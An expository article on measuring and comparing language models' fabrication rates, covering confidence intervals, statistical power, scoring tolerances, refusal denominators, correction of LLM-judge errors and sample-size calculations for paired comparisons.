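# Comparing fabrication rates across many language models: sample size, significance testing and comparability over time

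## What a fabrication benchmark measures and why its scores carry error

A fabrication benchmark measures how often language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state false answers as fact. A researcher puts the same set of questions with known answers to several models and counts the false answers that each model presents as true. A model's fabrication rate is that count divided by its total number of responses. A refusal ("I do not have that figure") is not a fabrication, so the rate differs from an ordinary error rate. A model can keep its fabrication rate low by knowing many answers or by declining to guess.

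People mostly use fabrication rates to compare two models, or this year's model with last year's. Whether a comparison holds up depends on three questions. How many facts, countries and prompts are needed to detect a difference of a given size? How can a researcher test many models at once without reporting differences that arose by chance? When do scores from different dates still measure the same thing, given that models, prompts and scoring methods change?

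### A benchmark of AI statistics for countries worldwide

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested what language models know about the state of AI in different countries. The true answers came from the Global AI Dataset, a database that Hung compiled from 11 international sources. Hung chose six years between 2010 and 2023 and 18 indicators from the database, including the number of AI publications, the number of AI-related bills enacted into law and the computing power used to train AI models. Each fact in the benchmark is the value of one indicator for one country in one year. The database held verified values for about 2,990 of these facts.

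Each fact became three prompts, each a different wording of the question. The direct prompt asked for the number, the comparative prompt asked how the country performed relative to its regional average, and the contextual prompt set the question inside a short description of a policy analysis. Four models answered all three prompts for every fact, giving 35,880 responses, or 8,970 per model. Hung also asked the models about a random 5% of the facts twice, to see whether their answers stayed the same.

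| Model | Developer | Fabrication rate | Agreement when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI (France) | 61.2% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek (China) | 67.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba Cloud (China) | 73.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 85.1% | 93.8% |

The four models almost always gave a number, refusing in less than 0.1% of responses. Across all four, the number was wrong in 71.8% of responses and right in 27.4%. All four models came out in 2025, so the rates describe that generation. An earlier pilot, *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), put 1,704 prompts about 213 countries to one small model, Llama-3 8B, but did not check whether its numbers were true.

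If the models in the table are ranked, Mistral Large 3 comes first and Llama 4 Maverick last, 23.9 percentage points apart. Only 6.1 points separate Mistral Large 3 from DeepSeek-V3-0324, so another set of questions might have put DeepSeek ahead.

### What a sample of facts can show

Most readers want to know how the models would do on other questions of the same kind, beyond these 2,990 facts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore bases its statistical method on treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Anthropic's plain-language companion piece, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population the "question universe". The observed rate is then an estimate of the rate in the whole population, and a different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different estimate.

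Suppose a benchmark tests model A on 100 facts and model B on another 100. Model A fabricates on 61 and model B on 67, close to the two lowest rates in Hung's table. The standard error is the typical distance, due to sampling, between an estimate and the true value. For a rate p measured on n independent draws, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n). For model A that is √(0.61 × 0.39/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and for model B it is 4.7 points.

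A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Model A's interval is 51% to 71% and model B's is 58% to 76%. The 95% means that if a researcher repeated the exercise many times with fresh facts, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

The model gap is the difference between two models' fabrication rates, here six points. Because the two models were tested on separate sets of facts, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, √(4.9² + 4.7²), or 6.8 points. The gap is smaller than its standard error, and its confidence interval runs from 7 points in model B's favour to 19 points in model A's. Testing both models on the same facts usually allows a more precise comparison.

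A significance test turns the same information into a probability. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models had the same true rate. For the six-point gap in the example, with 100 facts per model, that probability is about 38%. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the probability is below 5%, which for this kind of test means a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, so the gap in the example is far from significant.

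The test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the models do not differ, and the 5% threshold holds that risk at 5% per test. A false negative is the failure to find a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. If the true gap between A and B is six points, a test with 100 facts per model detects it only about 14% of the time. With 1,000 facts per model, the power rises to about 80%. A finding of "no significant difference" on a small benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that the models are equal, because the test would probably have missed a difference of this size.

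The formula relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept using the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty on smaller ones. The intervals in the 100-fact example are therefore rough.

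The uncertainty in a score also depends on which questions the claim covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) analyzes 22 models and gives wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. It notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks people rarely want a claim about only the questions in the test. Such a claim suits cases like a driving test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to learn that list.

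Hung's benchmark is large by these standards. With 8,970 responses per model, Miller's formula gives each fabrication rate a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the gap between Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 is more than eight standard errors. However, this calculation understates the error because it treats three wordings of the same question as independent draws and ignores errors that collecting more responses would not reduce.

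### Where the error comes from

Hung used the facts for which the database had a verified value, rather than a random sample, and their mix strongly affects the score. The average share of correct answers was 1.8% on the two "safety" indicators, which cover the computing power used to train AI models and the size of those models, and 42.2% on the "regulation" indicators. Safety questions accounted for 342 of each model's 8,970 responses, or about 4%. If they had made up a fifth, the same models would have answered about 23% of questions correctly overall instead of 27%. Random selection is unusual in benchmarks generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% selected at least some of their questions at random.

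The indicators also cover different sets of countries. In Hung's data, a World Bank index of digital government covers 198 countries, while the share of women among new computer science PhDs is available for only 16. The two indicators on security breaches cover about 36 countries, most of them European. A single worldwide rate therefore combines questions about nearly every country with questions about a few rich ones, and Hung suspects that this helps explain the unexpectedly lower fabrication rates for the Global South. Adding more indicators for the same 36 countries would show little about how a model performs on the rest.

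Wording changed the fabrication rate by more than the gap between the two best models. The rate was 75.9% for the direct wording, 72.4% for the contextual one and 67.0% for the comparative one. Part of this spread probably reflects a change of task, since asking how a country compares with its region differs slightly from asking for its number. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts prompts as variants of one another only if they keep the task and the answer format fixed. Four wordings that met this rule gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

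Other evidence suggests that wording matters more. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how scores respond to changes that preserve a question's meaning, such as typos, padding and paraphrases. Messing cites it as finding that these changes explain nearly half of the variance in performance. The size of the effect evidently depends on what a researcher changes. It is safest for a fabrication benchmark to measure the effect, as Hung did, and to give every model the same wordings, so that any shift common to all models cancels out when their scores are compared.

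A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. A language model generates text by choosing among possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hung set it to zero, where the model always takes the most likely word and should give the same response every time, but the two responses to a repeated prompt agreed 90.1% of the time. For models accessed over the internet, the translation and grammar benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) suggests that the hardware and how the provider groups requests can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely. One changed word can then change the rest of the response. On this account, temperature zero limits the variation to a few near-ties but does not remove it.

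Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the variance in this probability between questions is 1/12, and the randomness of a single answer adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging several answers per question would shrink the 1/6. At temperature zero, every probability rounds to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. The total is therefore the same, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

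A score would still be inexact even if a model's answers were perfectly repeatable. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The choice of questions alone gives the number right a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two questions doesn't reliably show that one model is better.

The last source of error is the judge, meaning the rule, program, language model or person that decides whether a response is a fabrication. Hung used a program that compared the number in each response with the verified value, and checked a random 5% of its decisions by hand. Such a program gives consistent verdicts, but it can repeat the same mistake. Language models are less consistent judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judge models scored the same outputs. The standard deviation between judges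 ranged from 0.100 to 0.221 depending on the metric, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 when one judge scored the same output ten times. On the faithfulness metric, one judge gave an average of 0.898 and another 0.823, a difference that rerunning either judge would not have removed.

Messing estimated how much each of these choices contributes to the error in a score. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, disagreement between judges over particular responses for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, differences between questions within a subject category accounted for 72.2%. A benchmark like Hung's, with numerical answers and mechanical scoring, is probably more like MMLU in this respect, while one that relies on a language model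 to recognise fabrications in free text would be closer to the safety benchmark.

Adding facts to a benchmark reduces the error from the choice of facts and from the randomness of each answer, but not the error from using a single wording or a single judge, which shifts every response by the same amount. A larger benchmark therefore gives a narrower interval, but one still centred on the wrong value. In Messing's two applications, to safety ratings and to ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times the usual estimate. An offset that is the same for all models cancels out when their scores are compared, but the offsets of language-model judges often differ between models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists known judge biases toward longer responses,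 confident responses and the judge's own output, and shows that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives.

### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Most benchmark papers do not use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read 445 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 16.0% did so. This category is broad, so the share that tested differences between models for significance may be lower. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and it predates the recent papers on evaluation statistics, so practice may have improved since. Its recommendations include reporting a benchmark's sample size and justifying its statistical power.

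In the essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo found that when AI developers put error bars on their charts at all, the bars usually show one standard error on either side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but viewers tend to assume it almost certainly does. The only report Arawjo came across with 95% confidence intervals as error bars was from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and its bars were so faint that they were hard to see.

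## Deciding which answers count as fabrications

Two researchers can score the same responses and get very different fabrication rates. They may disagree about how wrong an answer has to be to count as a fabrication, whether to include refusals in the total, or what a particular response says. Several recent studies show that these choices can also change which model has the lowest rate.

### Wrong numbers and the 10% tolerance

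Hung's program sorted every response into one of five categories. A number within 10% of the verified value counted as accurate, and any other number as a "confident fabrication". The other three categories were honest refusals, vague descriptions without a figure, and answers about the wrong country, year or indicator. Together they made up about 1% of responses, so in practice the program separated right numbers from wrong ones.

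The program counted a number as a fabrication if it was off by more than 10%, without measuring the model's confidence or whether the model had invented the number. If a country had 1,000 AI publications, answers of 1,101 and 50,000 were both fabrications. A model that recalled the previous year's figure, or one from another database, was judged the same way as a model that made a number up. The average fabrication rate of 71.8% is therefore best read as the share of responses whose number missed by more than 10%.

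A different tolerance would have given different rates and perhaps a different order. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Naser asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and looked up the 69,557 references in three databases. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a real publication. The main analysis used a threshold of 80 for accepting a reference as real, and a second analysis used 65. The table shows six of the ten models.

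| Model | Fabricated references, threshold 80 | Rank | Fabricated references, threshold 65 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 3 | 14.0% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

With the looser threshold, Llama 4 Maverick moved from 10 points behind GPT-5-nano to 6 points ahead of it.

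The looser threshold was probably more accurate. Naser had another language model search the web for a sample of the references. It classified 71 of the 75 references with scores between 65 and 79 as real, and 8 of the 75 with lower scores. If those proportions hold for the whole collection, about 17% of the references were not real, compared with the 42% that the main threshold implies. Most of the "hallucinated" references were evidently real publications with some details wrong. A benchmark could reasonably count those as errors, but calling them invented would be misleading.

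Fabrication rates also depend on which kinds of statement count. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) compared versions of one small model on 240 financial summaries. A version trained on 1,000 financial texts stated an invented sum of money in 82.5% of summaries, and a version trained on 3,500 did so in 64.6%. For unsupported claims without a figure, such as "stable debt levels", the first version had the lower rate, at 3.8% compared with 9.6%. Part of the difference arose because the second version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented sums.

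Researchers can guard against this problem with little extra work by rescoring the stored responses at several tolerances and reporting whether the models' ranking changes.

### Why fabrication looked higher for richer countries

In Hung's study, models fabricated more about the richer countries of the Global North than about the Global South. The two Western models had a fabrication rate of 78.8% for the North and 68.8% for the South, and the two Chinese models had rates of 77.2% and 65.2%. Africa had the highest share of correct answers of any region, at 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for Europe. Hung had expected more fabrication about poorer countries, because less of the models' training text concerns them.

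Hung offers two explanations that don't rely on the models knowing more about poorer countries. One is the proportional tolerance, which accepts any answer within 10% of the true count. If a low-income country published 44 AI papers, an answer of 40 passes, but if the US published 15,000, an answer of 12,000 fails. However, this example compares a miss of 9% with a miss of 20%. An answer of 13,600 for the US would also have missed by 9% and passed. For counts below 10, the tolerance is very strict, because only the exact number passes.

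Small values are easier to guess exactly, which probably helps accuracy. Many countries enact no AI law in a given year, so a model that answers "zero" is often right without knowing anything about the country. Hung makes a similar point about the yes-or-no indicator for whether a country has published a national AI strategy. Both indicators belong to the "regulation" theme, which had the highest accuracy.

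The other explanation, the choice of facts, can account for only a small part of the gap between the Global North and South. The database has verified values for computing power and model size almost only for a few rich countries, and the models got nearly all of these wrong. The published rates imply that about 44% of the questions concerned the North. Even if these included all the questions on computing power and model size, removing those questions would lower the North's rate only from about 78% to 76%, compared with 67% for the South.

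Hung's regression also adjusts for model, year and theme, and the reversal remains, with the odds of a fabrication about half as high for African countries as for European ones. The themes are broad, so differences between indicators within a theme may still explain the reversal. A fairer test would compare regions on the same indicators and on values of similar size. Until someone runs that test, the reversal is weak evidence about how accurately models can answer questions about different regions.

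### Questions about things that do not exist

A wrong number can be an inaccurate version of a real one, so researchers need a tolerance for how far off an answer can be before it counts as a fabrication. When a question is about something that does not exist, any specific answer is an invention, so no tolerance is needed.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used this approach to test 35 open-weight models, processing 172 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Roig gave the models documents generated from a database of made-up facts and asked questions about them. Some questions concerned people, organizations or details that appeared nowhere in the documents, and only these counted toward the fabrication rate. With documents totalling about 32,000 tokens and the most favourable settings for each model, the best model invented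 answers to 1.19% of these questions and the median model to about 25%.

Three of Hung's models, or close relatives of them, also appear in Roig's study:

| Model | Wrong number about a country (Hung) | Invented answer about an absent item (Roig) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 73.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.1% | 28.1% |

The rates are far lower in Roig's study, and the order of DeepSeek and Qwen is reversed. The comparison is rough, because Roig may have used a different release of DeepSeek-V3 and reports each model's best result across several settings. The two benchmarks also measure different abilities. Hung's tested whether models could recall a statistic, while Roig's tested whether they could detect and report that the answer was missing. A model can be good at finding facts but bad at reporting that there are none. Llama 3.1 70B, for example,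 answered 90% of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document, but invented an answer to 53% of the questions that had none.

Some more recent models decline many questions, but they do so only a little more often when no correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. The change raised the rate at which models declined to answer by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

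It is hard to check that something does not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models for computer code and counted references to software packages that do not exist. Such references are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name. Early versions of the study compared the names with lists from 2025. In November 2026, Churilov checked them against the live registries, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Some packages that had been counted as invented were published after the lists were made but before the models named them. In many other cases the code was correct, but the name a programmer types in the code differs from the name of the package.

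Agencies also revise statistics for countries, so a benchmark needs to record which edition of the data it treats as true.

### All responses, attempted answers or single claims

Hung's four models almost never refused, so it made no difference whether refusals counted in the total. Some other models refuse often enough for it to matter. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, the share of questions that a model declined even though the correct option was present ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%. Among Churilov's five models, the share of prompts that produced a refusal or no usable code ranged from 1.27% to 31.51%.

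Churilov reports the share of all responses that contain an invented package, and the share of all package mentions that are invented. Dividing the share of all responses by the share of prompts that a model attempted gives a third rate, for attempted answers only:

| Model | Refusals | Share of all responses | Share of attempted answers | Share of package mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% | 5.02% |
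| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% | 3.63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% | 4.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% | 4.77% |

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 rank differently depending on whether the fabrication rate is calculated over all prompts or only those the model attempted. Each model received 39,969 prompts, and about 859 of GPT-5.4-mini's responses contained an invented package, compared with about 1,063 of DeepSeek's. But GPT-5.4-mini attempted only about 27,400 prompts, while DeepSeek attempted about 39,200, so GPT-5.4-mini has the higher rate among attempted answers, at 3.1% compared with 2.7%.

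A significance test cannot settle which model is ahead, because the order depends on which responses are counted. Churilov found a significant difference across all responses. Among attempted answers, the difference is in the opposite direction and is about 3.2 standard errors, by the standard-error formula for separate samples. The rate across all responses measures how often a prompt produces a fabrication, while the rate among attempted answers indicates how far a user can trust an answer once the model gives one.

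Fabrication rates among attempted answers are hard to compare because models attempt different questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often on facts that were harder to recall, while two smaller Gemini models never refused. Counting only attempted answers would therefore score the first group on easier questions. *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which 20 models simulate environments in text, cautions against comparing such rates between models for this reason. Its main score counts refusals as failures, because a simulator that refuses to respond is useless. All 3,696 refusals came from four Claude models, which refused more than half of their items.

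Some benchmarks use another denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare assistants, divides fabrications by the number of questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including refusals. This can widen the gap between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of subjects correctly, but Llama abstained on 31.2% and Gemma on only 2.5%. Their fabrication rates are 30.0% and 58.7% across all responses, 43.6% and 60.2% among attempted answers, and 49.0% and 95.9% by MedMemoryBench's method. That method measures how often a model fabricates when it fails to answer correctly, but not how often it fails, so a model that answers 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and fabricates the other answer has a rate of 100%.

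When a response can contain several claims, the researcher must also choose whether to count responses or claims. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods can rank models differently. If one false claim makes the whole response a fabrication, long answers are at a disadvantage. Counting claims removes that disadvantage but gives more weight to prompts on which a model writes a lot. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952 to the same prompts.

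For a benchmark that asks for single statistics, the best main measure is the share of all responses that are fabricated, because every model is scored on the same prompts. A model that refuses every prompt would score a perfect 0%, so researchers should also report the shares of correct answers and refusals. To compare two models on attempted answers only, researchers can use the prompts that both attempted, although this will probably leave out many of the harder ones.

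### How errors by the judge change the rate

Even with a clear rule, the judge will misclassify some responses. Its sensitivity is the share of real fabrications that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true fabrication rate is p, the rate that the judge reports is, on average:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

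Suppose models A and B both fabricate 10% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both. Its specificity is 95% for A but 90% for B, perhaps because of B's writing style. Out of 1,000 responses from each model, 100 are fabrications, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of A's other 900 responses and 90 of B's. The observed rates are 13.5% for A and 18% for B.

The models are equally good, but B appears to be 4.5 points worse. With 1,000 responses per model, this false gap is 2.8 standard errors, so it would be statistically significant.

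If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, its errors shrink any real gap between their fabrication rates but do not create one. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.85, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5.

The judge tends to report too many fabrications when they are rare, because most responses are then candidates for a false alarm, and too few when they are common, because missed fabrications then matter more. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the switch at a true fabrication rate of 33% for model A's judge and 50% for model B's.

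If a researcher knows the judge's error rates, reversing the equation recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model B, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 10%. In practice, the researcher estimates sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

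*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct the results for others can do more harm than no correction. In the example, applying the judge's error rates on model A to model B gives a corrected rate of 15.3% and widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 5.3.

Fiedler found a more serious case with real data. Two judges scored answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. In mathematics, the better judge had a similar J for both models, 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval, and the difference in J between models, before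 anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

### Correcting judge scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of responses, and the researcher uses the sample to measure how far the judge is off on average. Suppose that the judge scores 1,200 responses from model B:

1. The researcher draws 200 of the responses at random, and people label them. They find 20 fabrications, or 10%.
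2. On the same 200 responses, the judge flagged 36, or 18%. It caught 18 of the 20 fabrications and raised 18 false alarms, so it overstated the rate by 8 points.
3. On the other 1,000 responses, the judge flagged 180, or 18%. Subtracting the 8 points gives a corrected rate of 10%.
4. The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets of responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that here becomes √(0.18 × 0.82/1,000 + (0.10 − 0.08²)/200), or 2.5 points. The 0.10 is the share of labelled responses on which the judge and the people disagreed.

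The correction removes the bias, but in this example the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the 200 human labels alone, which has a standard error of 2.1 points.

A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight. It takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses minus its rate on the labelled ones, multiplies the difference by the weight, and adds the result to the human rate of 10%. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 gives the human rate alone. The best weight here is about 0.4, which reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. Without the judge, people would have had to label about 296 responses to achieve that precision.

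Doing the same for model A gives a corrected gap of zero with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The correction removes the false finding, but the comparison could still miss a real gap of several points. Its precision depends largely on the number of human labels, and judging thousands more responses by machine can't make up for having few of them.

Prediction-powered inference requires random sampling and separate labels for each model. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity works even if the labelled sample contains a different proportion of fabrications from the benchmark, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. With this correction, researchers can label more of whichever kind of response contributes most to the uncertainty.

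### How many labels, and how good a judge

Researchers often justify using a judge by showing that it agrees well with people on a small sample. In simulations from September 2026, Arawjo found that high agreement does not prevent false positives. For numerical ratings, the risk was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards. For yes-or-no verdicts, which most fabrication benchmarks use, higher agreement did reduce the risk. But even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), a strongly biased judge led to false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

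Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grades agreed substantially with those of trained raters. The models' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' grades for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the models' grades with 30 human labels per topic removed the difference. Across 300 different random samples of labels, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, as expected with a 5% threshold.

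Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (here, per model) and treats 15 as the minimum. If all models answered the same prompts, people should label the responses to the same sample of prompts for every model. These responses should not include any that the researcher used to tune the judge, since the judge will look better than it is on those.

Thirty labels are enough for a valid test but usually too few for a useful estimate of the fabrication rate. At a true rate of 10%, 30 responses contain about three fabrications. Model A's judge also has about an 18% chance of making no errors on those 30 responses, and the correction would then treat the judge as perfect. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses to the labelled sample, one false alarm and one missed fabrication.

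A judge's usefulness depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4, where each human label is worth about 1.5 labels without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use, and the researcher should improve it or analyze the human labels alone. When fabrications are rare, even a judge that sounds accurate can be only just good enough. Model B's judge is right 90% of the time but scores only 0.39, because half of the responses it flags are false alarms.

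The same correction works for a mechanical judge. Hung's hand check of the program's decisions covered about 1,800 responses, or 450 per model. That would be enough to correct each model's rate, but Hung does not report how often the hand check and the program disagreed.

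## How many prompts are needed to tell two models apart

The number of prompts needed to compare two models depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, how much results vary from prompt to prompt, and the significance threshold and power the researcher chooses. The calculation is simplest when each prompt is treated as an independent draw. Prompts about the same country often give similar results, which usually raises the number of prompts needed.

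### From a gap to a number of prompts

Suppose a researcher tests models A and B on separate, equally sized sets of prompts. The difference in their fabrication rates is significant at the 5% level if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give a significant result only half the time. To give a significant result 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

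With n prompts per model, the standard error of the gap is √(V/n), where V is the sum of the two models' variances, pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB). Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

The squared term in brackets is 7.85. If A fabricates 20% of the time and B 25%, V is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and n is 7.85 × 0.3475/0.05², or about 1,090 prompts per model. If A fabricates 2% of the time and B 3%, V falls to 0.0487, but the gap falls to 0.01, so n rises to about 3,820.

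Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts. A researcher with a fixed number of prompts can rearrange the formula to get the minimum detectable difference, 2.80 × √(V/n). The 1.96 is for a single test, so testing many models at once calls for a stricter threshold and therefore more prompts.

The formula uses the rates that the judge reports, and an imperfect judge usually makes the gap between models look smaller. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for both models, true rates of 20% and 25% appear as 22% and 26.25%. The comparison then needs about 1,590 prompts per model instead of 1,090.

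### Giving both models the same prompts

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompts, which allows a paired comparison. For each prompt, the researcher scores a fabrication as 1 and any other response as 0, then subtracts model A's score from model B's. The average of these differences is the gap between the two models' fabrication rates. This estimate is usually more precise than one from separate sets of prompts, because some prompts are hard for both models, and when both fabricate, the difference is zero.

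The sample-size formula stays the same, except that V is now the variance of the paired difference:

V = pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) − 2r√(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. It is 0 if knowing which prompts A fabricates on does not help predict which ones B fabricates on, and it grows as the models fabricate on more of the same prompts. For rates of 20% and 25%, a correlation of 0.5 reduces V from 0.3475 to 0.1743 and the number of prompts from 1,090 to about 550. For rates of 2% and 3%, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of prompts from 3,820 to about 2,700.

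When fabrications are rare, a correlation of 0.3 requires a lot of overlap. Model B would have to fabricate on 39% of the prompts on which model A fabricates, compared with 3% if the two were unrelated.

The table gives the number of prompts per model at 5% significance and 80% power.

| Fabrication rates | Separate prompts | Same prompts, r = 0.3 | Same prompts, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 21% | 25,580 | 17,910 | 12,790 |
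| 20% and 22% | 6,510 | 4,560 | 3,260 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 760 | 550 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 200 | 150 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 1,030 | 730 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 | 2,700 | 1,950 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 820 | 600 |

A correlation of about 0.5 is a reasonable first guess. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's results, which implies a correlation near 0.5. As a rule of thumb, then, the standard error of the gap in a paired comparison is about the same as the standard error of either model's own rate.

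Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found much the same in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, or correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.81. Both studies measured correct answers, and the correlation could be different for fabrications, especially if one model often refuses. A researcher can estimate the correlation with a small pilot. If they plan for 0.5 and it turns out to be 0.4, the comparison of 20% and 25% needs about 660 prompts instead of 550.

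Kotawala mistakenly describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired. Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and it subtracts twice the covariance between the two models' scores, the term that pairing contributes. When each model answers every prompt once, Kotawala's and Miller's formulas are identical. The factor of 2.15 correctly measures the gain from pairing, but it does not show any advantage over Miller's method.

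### Discordant prompts and McNemar's test

When verdicts are yes or no, only the prompts on which the two models differ carry information about which is better. Statisticians call these discordant. With 550 prompts, rates of 20% and 25% and a correlation of 0.5, the expected results are:

| | B fabricates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricates | 75 | 35 |
| A does not | 62 | 378 |

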